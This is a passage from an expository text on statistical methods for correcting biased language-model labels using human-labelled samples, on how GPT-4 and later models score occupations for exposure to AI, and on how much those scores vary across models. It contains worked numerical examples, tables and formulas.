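Here θ̂ is the corrected estimate, f(x) is the model's label for text x (1 or 0), and y is the human label. N is the number of texts that only the model has labelled, and n is the number labelled by both the model and people. The sum before the minus sign runs over the N texts and gives the average of the model's labels. The sum after it runs over the n texts and gives the model's average error.

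Suppose a model labels 10,000 texts and flags 30% of them. People and the model then both label a separate random sample of 500 texts from the same collection.

| | People label it "yes" | People label it "no" | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model labels it "yes" | 90 | 60 | 150 |
| Model labels it "no" | 10 | 340 | 350 |
| Total | 100 | 400 | 500 |

The model also flags 30% of the sample, but people flag only 20%. False alarms make up 12% of the sample and misses 2%, so the model overestimates the share by 10 points, and the corrected estimate is 30% − 10 points = 20%.

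The standard error, which measures the random uncertainty in an estimate, is:

SE = √[ V(f − y)/n + V(f)/N ]

V stands for variance, a measure of how much a quantity varies from text to text. The variance of the model's error is 0.13 and that of its labels is 0.21, so the standard error is √(0.13/500 + 0.21/10,000), or about 1.7 points. The 500 human labels alone would give √(0.16/500), or about 1.8 points. The 10,000 model labels add almost no precision because the model's errors vary nearly as much as the human labels do. A researcher who used the model's labels without correction would report 30% with a standard error of about 0.5 points, an estimate that looks far more precise but is wrong by ten points.

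### Weighting the model's labels

If the model is poor enough, the plain correction is less precise than the human labels alone. Angelopoulos, Duchi and Zrnic (2023), in *PPI++*, solve this by giving the model's labels a weight, λ:

θ̂ = (1/n) Σ y_i + λ × [ (1/N) Σ f(x_j) − (1/n) Σ f(x_i) ]

With λ = 0 the researcher uses only the human labels, and with λ = 1 the formula is the plain correction. The part in square brackets is the share of texts the model flags in the large set minus the share it flags in the sample. If the model flagged 30% of the large set but 33% of the sample, the sample probably contained, by chance, a slightly higher share of true cases than the large set. The plain correction would then lower the human figure by the full three percentage points.

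For an average, the best weight is the covariance of the model's labels and the human ones, divided by V(f) × (1 + n/N). In the example this is 0.12 / (0.21 × 1.05), or about 0.54. In the table, people found true cases among 60% of the items the model labelled "yes" and 3% of those it labelled "no". The weight is well below 1 because a "yes" rather than a "no" from the model raises the chance of a true case by only 57 percentage points, not 100.

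With this weight, the estimate is still 20%, and the standard error falls to about 1.4 points. Without the model, a researcher would need about 845 human labels to get the same standard error, so using the model's labels reduces the number of human labels needed by about 345.

Dell and Rambachan give a formula for this equivalent number in *The Measurement Revolution?* (2026), the written companion to their lectures. The number depends on the correlation between the model's labels and the human ones. The table applies the formula to 500 human labels, 10,000 model labels and a true rate of 20%.

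| Correlation with the human labels | Equivalent number of human labels | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 547 | 1.7 points |
| 0.5 | 656 | 1.6 |
| 0.65 (the example) | 845 | 1.4 |
| 0.8 | 1,280 | 1.1 |
| 0.9 | 2,190 | 0.9 |

Having the model label more texts soon stops helping. With a million model labels instead of 10,000, the example's 500 human labels would give an estimate about as precise as 875 human labels alone. A more accurate model or more human labels would help much more.

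The human labels do not depend on the model, so a researcher who switches models can run the new one on the same 500 texts and correct again. Correction moves every model's estimate towards the result that human labels would give, and an inaccurate model only widens the confidence interval. A researcher could still try 20 models and report the most convenient corrected estimate, but these will differ much less than the uncorrected estimates.

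### Design-based supervised learning

Egami, Hinck, Stewart and Wei proposed this method in *Using Imperfect Surrogates for Downstream Inference* (2023). It gives every text a corrected label, which the researcher then uses in an ordinary regression:

ỹ_i = g_i + (R_i / π_i) × (y_i − g_i)

Here ỹ_i is the corrected label for text i, and y_i is the human label. R_i is 1 if people labelled the text and 0 otherwise, and π_i is the probability that the text was selected for human labelling. The term g_i is a prediction of the human label, usually between 0 and 1. It comes from a small statistical model fitted to the human-labelled sample, with the language model's label and other known facts about the text as predictors.

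Suppose the researcher draws the 500 texts from within the 10,000, so that π is 0.05. The statistical model estimates that people confirm 60% of the language model's "yes" labels, so a flagged text outside the sample gets 0.60. A flagged text in the sample gets 0.60 + 20 × 0.40 = 8.6 if people confirm the label, and 0.60 − 20 × 0.60 = −11.4 if they reject it. These values make no sense for a single text, but the average over the whole collection is right because each sampled text represents 20 texts.

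The researcher splits the sample into parts and predicts each part with a small model trained on the others, so that a text's own human label is never used to predict it. This procedure is called cross-fitting. *Demystifying Prediction Powered Inference* (2026) warns that the guarantee of prediction-powered inference similarly holds only if the predictions are independent of the data used for the estimate. If a researcher rewrites the prompt until it does well on the 500 texts, the language model's error will look smaller there than it is elsewhere, so prompts need to be developed on a separate set of labelled texts.

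In tests on 18 social-science labelling tasks, Egami and colleagues' method had little bias, and its confidence intervals contained the true value about as often as they should.

### Gaps between groups

Both methods also correct regressions, including those in which the model's error rates differ between groups. In the previous section's example, the model put the abuse rates of two equally abusive groups of users at 22% and 30%. With 10,000 comments and 250 human labels per group, the sample would show on average that the model's estimate was two points too high in one group and ten in the other, and correcting for these errors would remove the false eight-point gap.

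The corrected gap has a standard error of about 2.8 points, compared with 3.6 from the human labels alone. This is precise enough to remove the false gap, but a real gap of five points would fail to reach significance more than half the time. With 2,000 human labels instead of 500, the standard error would be about 1.5 points.

A similar correction exists for labels used as explanatory variables. Duan and Pelger (2026), in *Inference with AI-Generated Covariates*, combine it with an optimal weight and a rule for choosing which items people should label. In a study of news sentiment and share returns, their method gave a confidence interval about half as long as human labels alone did, roughly the same reduction as using four times as many human labels.

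Many studies average the labels before using them, for example to get the share of newspaper articles each year that mention uncertainty about economic policy. In the lecture *Measurement with Validation Samples* (2026), Dell and Rambachan use the human-labelled sample to correct each average before it serves as an explanatory variable. The corrected averages still contain random error but no systematic error, so economists can apply their standard adjustment for random error in an explanatory variable. That adjustment would not work on uncorrected averages, because the model's errors are not random.

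### Which method did better

*Benchmarking Debiasing Methods for LLM-based Parameter Estimates* (Audinet de Pieuchon, Daoud and colleagues, 2025) compared the two methods with each other and with using human labels alone. It used four datasets in which experts had already labelled every text: product reviews, news articles labelled for misinformation, short biographies, and German posts labelled for offensive language. The machine labels came from BERT (an older and much smaller language model), DeepSeek v3, Phi-4 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet.

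For each dataset, the researchers used all the expert labels to run a logistic regression, which relates a yes-or-no outcome to other variables, and treated its coefficients as the right answer. They then hid most of the expert labels and measured how close each method came to those coefficients using the rest, repeating every test 250 times. In one experiment, they increased the number of expert labels from 200. In the other, they fixed that number at 200, 1,000 or 5,000 and increased the number of machine-labelled texts.

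Averaged over all datasets and models, prediction-powered inference always had a smaller error than human labels alone. Design-based supervised learning did considerably better than either, except when experts had labelled nearly every text. More machine-labelled texts generally improved both correction methods.

On the misinformation dataset, design-based supervised learning was worse than both alternatives at every sample size, which the averages do not show. Audinet de Pieuchon and colleagues could not explain this, and the agreement between expert and model labels did not predict it. Prediction-powered inference is therefore the more cautious choice, though design-based supervised learning is probably better on average. The benchmark covered only short English and German texts, and only labels used as an outcome variable.

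### How many human labels

Dell and Rambachan suggest that a couple of hundred careful human labels are often enough for a yes-or-no category if the model is reasonably accurate. Audinet de Pieuchon and colleagues found both methods unstable below 200 labels. Samples of about this size suit estimates of a single overall rate for a fairly common category. Comparisons between groups need more labels, as the 2.8-point standard error above shows, and so do rare categories.

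Suppose only 1% of the 10,000 texts are true cases, and the model correctly flags 90% of them but wrongly flags 5% of the rest. The share estimated from its labels is then 5.9%. A random sample of 500 will contain about five true cases. The human labels alone give 1% with a standard error of 0.4 points, but the plain correction has a standard error of 1.0 point because it has to remove so many false alarms. The best weight on the model's labels brings the standard error back to about 0.4 points, so using the model adds little precision.

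The standard error falls to about 0.2 points if people label 250 of the texts the model flagged and 250 of the others, and the researcher weights each text to account for its chance of selection. This figure is optimistic, because most such samples will contain none of the cases the model missed, and a single missed case in the sample would raise the estimate by nearly 0.4 points.

Dell and Rambachan advise sampling more of the texts that are hard to label, such as those on which several models disagree. They warn against the common shortcut of labelling only texts that contain certain keywords. Texts without the keywords then cannot be selected, so the sample cannot be used to estimate the model's errors on them.

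### When the correction fails

A random sample can stop being random if coders skip texts they find too hard. Suppose they skip 40 texts, all of them among the 60 false alarms in the worked example. In the remaining 460 texts, people label 21.7% as positive and the model 23.9%, so the correction lowers the estimate by only 2.2 points. The researcher reports 27.8% instead of 20%, and the confidence interval does not account for the skipped texts.

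Poor human labels are just as harmful, because the method moves the estimate towards whatever the coders recorded. If the coders miss a fifth of the true cases, the corrected estimate is 16%, and more labels of the same quality only make the wrong figure look more certain. If they paste the texts into a chatbot, their labels may barely differ from the model's, and the estimate stays near 30%. Dell and Rambachan therefore recommend a small sample that the researcher supervises closely over a large one of doubtful quality.

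### Without a random human-labelled sample

Dell and Rambachan discuss what researchers can still do without such a sample in *Measurement Without Random Validation Samples* (2026), one of their lectures for the National Bureau of Economic Research, an American research organisation. Their proposals replace the random sample with assumptions about how models make mistakes.

Suppose nobody has trustworthy labels, but three models have labelled every text. The shares of the eight possible answer patterns then give seven independent numbers. There are also seven unknowns: the true rate, and each model's sensitivity and false-positive rate. If the models' mistakes are unrelated to each other and each model flags true cases more often than other texts, the researcher can solve for all seven.

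According to the lecture, the assumption that mistakes are unrelated does not hold for language models. It cites a 2025 study by Kim and colleagues of 349 models on one public leaderboard. When two models both answered a question wrongly, they chose the same wrong answer 42% of the time, compared with 13% expected by chance, and more accurate models tended to share more errors. The calculation would treat a shared mistake as agreement on the correct answer.

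Egami and Shin (2026), in *Debiased Inference for AI-Generated Data without Gold-Standard Labels*, weaken the assumption by requiring the models' mistakes to be unrelated only among texts with similar features, such as length, style and difficulty. They suggest choosing models from different families, and they recommend collecting some human labels if the assumption is still in serious doubt.

Researchers can also report a range of possible true rates instead of a single estimate. Chen, Rambachan and Tamer develop this approach in *Partial Identification from LLM Prompts* (2026), using limits on the models' error rates from outside tests. In a simple version with one model, suppose the tests show only that it catches at least 80% of true cases and wrongly flags at most 15% of the others. A measured rate of 30% is then compatible with any true rate from 17.6% to 37.5%. This range reflects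 the uncertainty about the model's errors, but it is wide, and it is valid only if those limits also hold for the researcher's texts.

Sometimes the only trustworthy labels come from another country or period, and the researcher has to assume that something about the model stays the same. Suppose the 500 labelled texts in the worked example come from one country, and the model flags 45% of the texts from another.

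| What stays the same | Calculation | Estimated true rate |
|---|---|---|
| The model's error rates: 90% of true cases flagged, 15% of the others ("measurement stability") | (0.45 − 0.15) / (0.90 − 0.15) | 40% |
| The meaning of a label: 60% of flagged texts are true cases, 2.9% of the others ("outcome stability") | 0.45 × 0.60 + 0.55 × 0.029 | 28.6% |

The same data give an estimate of 40% under one assumption and 28.6% under the other. Dell and Rambachan show that both assumptions can hold only if the true rate is the same in the two places or the model's labels perfectly predict the truth.

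They advise asking whether the outcome produces the signal or the signal merely predicts the outcome. A burned field changes what a satellite records, so stable error rates are plausible. A person's phone records only predict poverty, so a stable meaning is the better starting assumption. With abusive comments, the abuse is in the text the model reads, which suggests stable error rates, but that assumption would fail for a dialect the model misreads. The data sometimes show that an assumption is false. For example, if the model had flagged only 10% of the second country's texts, stable error rates would imply a negative true rate, which is impossible.

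### When nobody can label the truth

All these corrections assume that each item has a correct label that someone could in principle establish, and Ludwig and colleagues state this assumption explicitly. Careful reading can establish whether a report describes a protest or a comment is abusive, but not whether AI could halve the time a task takes.

A researcher could still ask people to rate 500 randomly chosen tasks and apply either method. The corrected average would estimate the average rating those people would have given all the tasks, with a valid confidence interval. If people and models both overrate what software can do, the correction would leave that error in place. Removing it would require timed trials on a random sample of tasks.

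## How GPT-4 scored occupations for exposure to AI

The best-known scores of how much AI could speed up each occupation are based on judgements rather than timed trials. They first appeared in 2023 in *GPTs are GPTs*, by Tyna Eloundou, Sam Manning, Pamela Mishkin and Daniel Rock, three of whom worked at OpenAI. *Science* published a version in 2024. The researchers wanted to know whether language models are a general-purpose technology, like printing or the steam engine, which spreads through the whole economy and prompts further inventions, so they needed to estimate how many kinds of work the models could speed up. Their measure does not separate work that AI would help people do from work it would take over.

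Researchers still use the scores in 2026. *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026) uses them to group occupations in payroll records that run to June 2026. In March 2026, Anthropic, which makes the Claude chatbot, combined them with records of what people use Claude for. An OpenAI report, *The AI jobs transition framework* (Richmond, 2026), takes its estimate of what AI could do in each job from them, but warns that exposure alone is too crude a measure to predict which jobs will change first.

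### The list of tasks

The scores start from O*NET, a free database of occupations that the US Labor Department sponsors. It profiles 923 occupations, using surveys of workers, occupational experts and other sources. Each profile lists the job's tasks in short statements. For example, one task of a casino cashier is to cash cheques and process credit card advances. Every task belongs to a single occupation, but O*NET also links most tasks to more general "detailed work activities", which several occupations can share. The release that Eloundou and colleagues used contained 19,265 tasks and 2,087 activities.

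O*NET's *Task Statements* classifies a task as "core" if its relevance rating is at least 67% and its average importance rating is at least 3.0, and as "supplemental" otherwise. Most of the published occupation scores give a core task twice the weight of a supplemental one.

The O*NET database has changed since 2023, but the 2023 scores are still based on the older list. The August 2026 release alone included new task ratings for 205 occupations, according to O*NET's *What's New?*.

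### The question put to the raters

Raters had to imagine a worker of average skill who has a laptop and "the most powerful OpenAI large language model". The model could read and write text, but it could take in only about 2,000 words at a time and had no information about the past year unless the worker supplied it. The raters judged whether access to the model would at least halve the time a task took at equal quality. Quality counted as equal if the person receiving the work would not notice, or would not care, that the worker had used a model.

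| Class | Rule | Example in the rubric |
|---|---|---|
| E0, no exposure | The chatbot would not halve the time, or the task needs a lot of human interaction | Repairing products that failed an inspection |
| E1, direct exposure | The chatbot alone would halve the time | Applying theory to create new computer technology |
| E2, exposure through software | The chatbot alone might not halve the time, but it is easy to imagine added software that would | Prescribing antihistamines |
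| E3, exposure through images | The time would fall significantly if the worker also had a system that can view and create images | Reading text from PDFs |

For E2, raters had to imagine software such as tools that search a company's records or suggest replies for customer service staff. The researchers counted E3 as E2 in all their analyses.

The threshold of one half makes the label simple but loses information. A task that falls from 60 minutes to 35 is labeled E0, the same as a task the model cannot help with at all. The researchers call the threshold somewhat arbitrary, and they set it high partly because they expected real time savings to be smaller than the raters' estimates.

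Some of the rubric's explanations don't address time. Its reason for the E1 example is that a model can learn the relevant theory during training. That may be true, but knowing the theory is only part of inventing something with it, so this doesn't show that a scientist using the model would finish in half the time.

The rubric also describes the chatbots of early 2023. Current chatbots can read much longer documents and search the web, so many tasks that were E2 then would now be E1 under the same rules. Newer models have also given the same tasks very different scores.

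### From classes to occupation scores

The researchers combined the task classes into three scores for each occupation. Suppose an occupation has ten equally weighted tasks, of which two are E1, five are E2 and three are E0.

| Score | What it counts | Result for the ten tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Alpha | E1 tasks | 2 / 10 = 0.20 |
| Beta | E1 tasks plus half of the E2 tasks | (2 + 2.5) / 10 = 0.45 |
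| Zeta | E1 and E2 tasks | (2 + 5) / 10 = 0.70 |

Alpha is meant as a lower limit on exposure and zeta as an upper limit. Beta, the researchers' main measure, gives E2 tasks half weight to allow for the investment that extra software requires. An occupation with nine E2 tasks and one E0 task would also have a beta of 0.45, although a chatbot alone would not halve the time for any of its tasks.

If the three E0 tasks in the example were core and the other seven supplemental, the E0 tasks would carry six of the 13 units of weight, and beta would fall from 0.45 to 0.35. These weights do not measure how long each task takes. Barbers had fairly high exposure, which the researchers attributed to treating all tasks as equally important, since this gave too little weight to cutting hair, a barber's most important task. Weighting by O*NET's importance ratings did not change their overall findings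 much.

The headline result depends heavily on the choice of score. By the human labels, 3% of American workers have more than half of their tasks exposed to a language model alone, and up to 49% do when added software is also counted. The corresponding figures in the *Science* version of *GPTs are GPTs* are 1.8% and just over 46% of jobs. The often-quoted figure of 19% of workers with at least half of their tasks exposed comes from the beta score.

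### The raters

The researchers labelled many of the tasks and activities themselves, including all the activities that clearly needed physical effort or skilled hands. Contractors who had previously reviewed the output of GPT-3, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 for OpenAI labelled the rest.

Most of the human labels were for general activities, and the raters usually did not know which occupations these belonged to. For example, casino cashiers and online merchants both "execute sales or other financial transactions", but the cashier hands over money in person, while the merchant may only need to send an e-mail. A single label for the activity applies to both occupations. The researchers later collected extra labels for the combinations of task and occupation on which the raters disagreed most.

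An early version of GPT-4 labelled every task, which it was shown with the name of its occupation. Its prompt was the rubric, which the researchers had altered slightly until the model's answers agreed better with a sample of their own labels.

Agreement between people and GPT-4 is therefore hard to interpret. They often rated different things under slightly different instructions, which would lower agreement. But GPT-4's prompt had been adjusted to fit the people's answers, which would raise it. Even high agreement would therefore not be independent confirmation.

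### Agreement task by task

The table shows how often the labels matched and how strongly they were correlated. It also compares GPT-4's labels with those it gave under a slightly different prompt.

| What is compared | People and GPT-4: agreement | Correlation | GPT-4 with two prompts: agreement | Correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct exposure or not (alpha) | 80.8% | 0.223 | 91.1% | 0.611 |
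| All three classes (beta) | 65.6% | 0.591 | 76.0% | 0.705 |
| Any exposure or none (zeta) | 82.1% | 0.654 | 82.4% | 0.680 |

GPT-4 and people agreed on direct exposure for 80.8% of tasks, but they would have agreed on about 75% by chance. People labelled about 15% of tasks as directly exposed and GPT-4 about 14%. If they had assigned those labels at random, both would have labelled 2% of tasks exposed and 73% not exposed. Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, is only about 0.23.

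The published percentages are enough to work out roughly how 1,000 tasks would divide.

| | GPT-4: directly exposed | GPT-4: not directly exposed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| People: directly exposed | 49 | 101 | 150 |
| People: not directly exposed | 91 | 759 | 850 |
| Total | 140 | 860 | 1,000 |

About two-thirds of the tasks that GPT-4 labeled directly exposed did not get that label from people, and vice versa. The two sets of labels nevertheless give almost the same average.

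People and GPT-4 disagreed on 344 tasks in 1,000 when choosing among all three classes. By the same arithmetic, one chose E1 and the other E2 in about 165 of these, so they disagreed about whether the worker would need extra software. In about 152, one chose E2 and the other E0, and in only about 27, one chose E1 and the other E0. More than 90% of the disagreements therefore involved E2, the class for which raters must imagine software.

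Rewording the prompt also changed how GPT-4 classified 24% of tasks. Across 750 occupations, its average beta was 0.33 with the prompt the researchers adopted and 0.26 with the other, compared with a human average of 0.29. With either prompt, GPT-4 matched the human classes on 65.6% of tasks, but the correlation was higher with the adopted prompt.

### Agreement on whole occupations

GPT-4 and people agreed much better on whole occupations than on single tasks. An occupation has about 19 tasks on average, and averaging the task ratings partly cancels disagreements in opposite directions. But averaging cannot remove GPT-4's general tendency to rate higher. The mean zeta across occupations was 0.55 for GPT-4 and 0.46 for people. When they disagreed on whether a task had any exposure, GPT-4 rated it as exposed about three times out of four. GPT-4 labelled 86 occupations as fully exposed, including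 accountants, journalists and legal secretaries, while people labelled 15.

The gap was not the same for all jobs. O*NET then sorted occupations into five groups by the preparation they require.

| Preparation required (example) | Alpha, people | Alpha, GPT-4 | Zeta, people | Zeta, GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Up to 3 months (dishwashers) | 0.03 | 0.04 | 0.09 | 0.08 |
| 3 to 12 months (bank tellers) | 0.07 | 0.12 | 0.24 | 0.27 |
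| 1 to 2 years (electricians) | 0.11 | 0.14 | 0.41 | 0.51 |
| 2 to 4 years (graphic designers) | 0.23 | 0.18 | 0.71 | 0.85 |
| 4 years or more (lawyers) | 0.23 | 0.13 | 0.63 | 0.76 |

GPT-4 and the human raters gave almost the same zeta scores to jobs that need little preparation, but GPT-4's scores were 13 or 14 points higher for jobs that need at least two years of preparation. Its alpha scores for those jobs were lower than the human raters', so it rated lawyers and designers as gaining less from a chatbot alone and more from software built around one. A study that compares graduate jobs with other jobs will therefore find a larger difference in zeta if it uses GPT-4's labels instead of the human ones.

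The researchers also compared their scores with older measures of exposure to automation and AI. Those measures, together with wages, accounted for 60% to 72% of the variation in scores between occupations. This is only weak evidence of validity, because the older measures are also mostly judgements or text comparisons, and several of them start from the same O*NET descriptions. The overlap shows that the scores separate office work from manual work in much the same way as the older measures do.

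### Limits that the researchers stated

Eloundou and colleagues conceded that their raters did not do the jobs in question, and warned that such raters might misjudge how reliable a model would be in unfamiliar work. Their other main concern was the task list, because it may leave out tacit skills, which workers use but cannot put into words, and because some tasks cannot begin until others are finished. They wrote that if a list of tasks is a poor description of how people do most jobs, their analysis "would largely be invalidated". *AI Exposure Scores* adds that trust and personal relationships are hard to judge outside a particular workplace.

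The researchers also noticed that people and GPT-4 tended to have trouble labelling three kinds of task. Some tasks, such as meetings and negotiations, would change only if several people changed their habits. Others, such as counselling, involve a rule or custom that calls for human judgement or empathy. For a third kind, such as making reservations, good software already exists. The rubric gives a worked example of each kind (negotiating a contract, prescribing medication and booking a restaurant table) and labels all three E2. A rater who follows these examples will count such tasks as exposed even where the obstacle is a law or other people's habits. The rubric also assigns E0 to tasks with a lot of human interaction, so someone labelling a negotiation could reasonably choose either E0 or E2.

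The released scores count the task of authorising drug refills and giving prescription information to pharmacies as fully exposed. Anthropic had not observed Claude doing this task, but agreed that a model could in theory speed it up. The label may well be right about speed, but a pharmacy will still want approval from someone with the authority to give it.

Eloundou and colleagues treated the human labels as their primary results, but Brynjolfsson and colleagues used GPT-4's beta scores to sort occupations into five groups from least to most exposed. Sorting removes any difference in overall level between the two sets of labels, but not differences in how they rank occupations. The five occupations with the highest beta according to people were survey researchers, writers, interpreters, public relations specialists and animal scientists. According to GPT-4, they were mathematicians, blockchain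 engineers, court reporters, proofreaders and correspondence clerks. The scores agree fairly well overall, so most occupations would probably be in the same group or a neighbouring one with either set of labels, but for occupations near a boundary, the group depends on the rater.

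## What changes when a different model scores the same occupations

GPT-4 scored American occupations in 2023, and newer models give the same jobs very different scores. In *How (un)Stable Are LLM Occupational Exposure Scores?*, Yin, Vu and Persico (2026) had GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 and Claude 4.5 label the same tasks using the rubric from *GPTs are GPTs*. The two models that disagreed most gave the same label to only 57% of the tasks. Average exposure was 3.6 times as high with one model's labels as with another's.

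The rubric asks every rater about the same imagined worker with the same early-2023 chatbot, so a rater shouldn't give higher scores because it is a stronger model. But a model trained later may instead judge the newer chatbots it has read about. Yin and colleagues therefore warn against giving an old rubric to a new model and comparing the result with the original scores. Changing the rater would change the scores even if AI had not improved.

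Published accounts disagree about whether the 14% to 51% range measures average exposure or the share of occupations that are highly exposed. In IZA World of Labor's *Workers deserve more honest estimates of AI job risk* (2026), Yin writes that it is the share of occupations with "high direct exposure". The working paper's abstract describes the 3.6-fold gap as a difference in mean exposure, and 51 divided by 14 is 3.6. *Should AI Be Measuring AI?*, an article from Yin's university, Northwestern, also applies the range to the tasks of the average job, and gives a separate range, 3% to 51%, for the share of occupations at "high risk". The 14% to 51% is therefore a range of averages, not of shares of occupations, although one model did rate 51% of occupations as high risk.

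Accountants were among the occupations whose scores differed most between models. Claude 4.5 rated them highly exposed, while Gemini 2.5 ranked them much lower. Scores also differed for advertising managers and chief executives.

### Employment estimates from different models' scores

Yin and colleagues then used each model's scores in a difference-in-differences analysis, which compares how an outcome changed over time in more exposed and less exposed jobs. The estimated effect on individual workers was 2.4 times as large with one model's scores as with another's. For counties, one model's scores gave a statistically significant negative estimate, and another's gave a positive estimate that was not statistically significant. The IZA article describes the positive estimate as a prediction of employment gains.

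Some of the 2.4-fold difference may arise because the models spread their scores over different ranges. Suppose employment falls by two percentage points more in the most exposed jobs than in the least exposed. If a model's scores run from 0.1 to 0.5, the coefficient is −5 points per unit of exposure. If another model ranks the jobs identically but its scores run from 0.1 to 0.9, the coefficient is −2.5.

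Ogut and Yin (2026), in *Partial Identification with Multiple Nonlinear Measurements of a Latent Regressor*, put occupation scores from GPT-4, GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 and Claude 4.5 on a common scale and linked them to 8.9 million records of American workers from 2015 to 2024. On that scale, the employment coefficients for the years after 2022 ranged only from −0.197 to −0.262.

Other choices affected the results more than the choice among these four models. An older measure of exposure, which compares job descriptions with the text of AI patents, gave a coefficient of +0.023. When Ogut and Yin dropped 2020 and 2021, the years when the pandemic shifted professional work online, their combined estimate changed from −0.239 to 0.042, which is indistinguishable from zero.

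The four models' scores also correlated with each other at above 0.88. This is hard to reconcile with Yin's remark in the Northwestern article that the models' rankings "barely correlate". A much larger British comparison also found that models broadly agree on rankings.

### Nine models and British jobs

The latest version of *Nine Raters, One Index* (Henseke, Davies and colleagues, 2025) compares five of OpenAI's GPT models, three of Google's Gemini models, and GLM 5.2, from a third company. It uses surveys in which British workers rated how important up to 44 activities, such as writing long documents or lifting heavy things, were in their jobs. Each model rated all 44 activities for each of 25 groups of occupations, 1,100 combinations in all.

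The models used a modified version of the 2023 rubric that lowered the time-saving threshold from 50% to 25%. They also returned a probability for each class instead of a single label. If a model gives an activity a 20% chance of being E0, 50% of E1 and 30% of E2, the activity's score is 0.50 plus half of 0.30, or 0.65. A job's score is the average of its activities' scores, weighted by the importance the worker reported for each.

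Henseke and colleagues changed one feature of the rating process at a time to see which ones affect the scores. The table gives the reliability of the resulting rankings of the 1,100 combinations. A value of 1 means that the ratings differ at most by a constant.

| What differs between the ratings | Reliability of one rating | Reliability of an average | Ratings averaged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random seed, Gemini 1.5 Pro | 0.962 | 0.992 | 5 |
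| Random seed, GPT-4o | 0.891 | 0.976 | 5 |
| Prompt wording, Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.845 | 0.956 | 4 |
| Model version, OpenAI | 0.841 | 0.963 | 5 |
| Model version, Google | 0.745 | 0.897 | 3 |
| Company | 0.756 | 0.903 | 3 |

Rerunning the same model changed little, and setting GPT-4o's temperature to zero made almost no difference. A researcher who reports near-identical results from repeated runs has therefore tested the least important source of variation. Replacing one Gemini version with another changed the ranking about as much as switching to another company's model, so a researcher who tests one current model from each company could underestimate how much the scores depend on the model.

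Taking all nine models together, the reliability of a single model's ratings was 0.75. The reliability of an average of k ratings is:

k × r / (1 + (k − 1) × r)

Here r is the reliability of one rating. With nine models and r at 0.75, the result is 6.75 / 7, or 0.96.

### Rankings and levels

The nine models ranked jobs in a broadly similar order of exposure, with rank correlations of 0.74 to 0.92 between pairs of models. But the share of British jobs scored as highly exposed (above 0.5) was under 0.1% with one model and 38% with another.

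Average exposure differed much less than the share of jobs above the cut-off, ranging from 0.29 to 0.46. The share can vary far more than the average because many jobs score close to the cut-off. Suppose one model's scores are spread evenly between 0.20 and 0.48, and another scores every job 0.10 higher. The jobs keep the same ranking, but the share above 0.5 rises from zero to 29%.

The wording of the threshold has a similar effect. When Henseke and colleagues asked about a time saving of 50% instead of 25%, the share of jobs scoring above 0.5 fell from 29% to 4%, but the rank correlation between the two sets of task ratings was 0.90. A headline such as "38% of jobs are highly exposed" therefore depends heavily on the model and the threshold, even if both are reasonable.

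Henseke and colleagues used each job's percentile rank in all their analyses. This works well for broad groups of occupations. The two more skilled groups ranked 37 percentile points above the two less skilled ones on average, and the gap was at least 31 points with every model. The ranks of single occupations are less certain. Media professionals ranked anywhere from 1st to 15th among 78 occupations, depending on the model, partly because the survey included only 34 of them.

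Ranks also discard information. They cannot show how much work AI could speed up, or whether that amount has grown.

Agreement on ranks may also show less about AI than it seems to. Ogut and Yin built a score from 232 job characteristics in O*NET, such as reading comprehension, use of e-mail and manual dexterity, without asking any rater about AI. Its rank correlation with their combined exposure score was 0.87. A model can therefore reproduce most of the ranking just by placing desk jobs above manual ones. Ranking desk jobs correctly against each other is a harder test, and the disagreements over accountants and advertising managers were of this kind.

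### Errors that all models share

Henseke and colleagues describe a model's rating with this equation:

G(r) = G* + b + δ(r) + u(r)

G(r) is the score model r gives to one activity in one group of occupations, and G* is the true exposure. The error b is the same for every model. The model's own tendency, δ, may come from its company or version. The noise, u, is specific to one model's rating of one activity and includes the randomness of a single run.

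Suppose the true exposure of an activity is 0.30, and every model overrates it by 0.15.

| | True exposure | Shared error | Own tendency | Noise | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 0.30 | +0.15 | +0.08 | −0.02 | 0.51 |
| Model B | 0.30 | +0.15 | −0.06 | +0.03 | 0.42 |
| Model C | 0.30 | +0.15 | −0.01 | −0.02 | 0.42 |
| Average | 0.30 | +0.15 | +0.003 | −0.003 | 0.45 |

Averaging the scores cancels out the models' individual tendencies and the noise, but not the error they share. The average is 0.45, and even the lowest of the three scores, 0.42, is well above the true value of 0.30. A researcher who sees only the scores would conclude that exposure is between 0.42 and 0.51. Adding more models would make the average more stable but would not move it closer to 0.30.

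Averaging scores across models reduces the effect of each model's own tendencies only if the models are varied enough. Nine models from one company could share a tendency, which would remain in their average.

Percentile ranks remove an error that all models share only if it is the same for every activity. If all models overrate writing by 0.15 but score lifting correctly, perhaps because they learned from the same public discussion of what AI can do, jobs with a lot of writing will rank too high. A regression on those ranks will then give a biased estimate, whichever model is used.

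High reliability does not rule out errors that the models share. About three-quarters of the variation in the nine models' ratings came from differences between the activities and occupations, and this part includes any shared error. The reliability of 0.96 therefore measures how well the average rating reproduces what the models have in common, including shared mistakes.

Ogut and Yin ran into the same limit with a different method. They developed a statistical check for measures that distort the true exposure, for example by exaggerating differences among highly exposed jobs. When they gave every measure the same distortion in simulations, the check detected almost none. They also found that the correlations between the four models' scores were below 0.1 after they removed what all the scores had in common. This is some evidence against errors shared by only two of the models, but an error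 shared by all four would have been removed with the common part.

Comparing the scores with other data can provide indirect evidence about what they measure. In the British survey, workers in more exposed jobs were more likely to report using AI software, but no more likely to report using automated machinery. This suggests that the scores measure more than a general tendency to use new technology. But public discussion could influence both the scores and the survey answers. If people constantly hear that AI helps with problem solving, models may overrate its usefulness there, and workers may be quicker to call their problem-solving software "AI". Henseke and colleagues concede that none of their checks can show that the shared error is zero.

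### Carrying disagreement into an estimate

A study that uses one model's scores reports a standard error that ignores the other models. Henseke and colleagues instead run every analysis nine times, once with each model's scores, and report the full range. They also combine the nine results with a formula that the statistician Donald Rubin developed for missing data:

combined standard error = √[ W + (1 + 1/m) × B ]

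W is the average of the squared standard errors, B is the variance of the estimates across models, and m is the number of models.

Workers whose exposure was higher by one interquartile range (the distance from the 25th to the 75th percentile) were 22.6 percentage points more likely to report using AI software. The typical standard error for a single model was 2.7 points, and the nine models' estimates had a standard deviation of 2.0 points. The combined standard error is √(2.7² + 10/9 × 2.0²), or 3.4 points. Disagreement between the models accounts for 38% of the combined variance.

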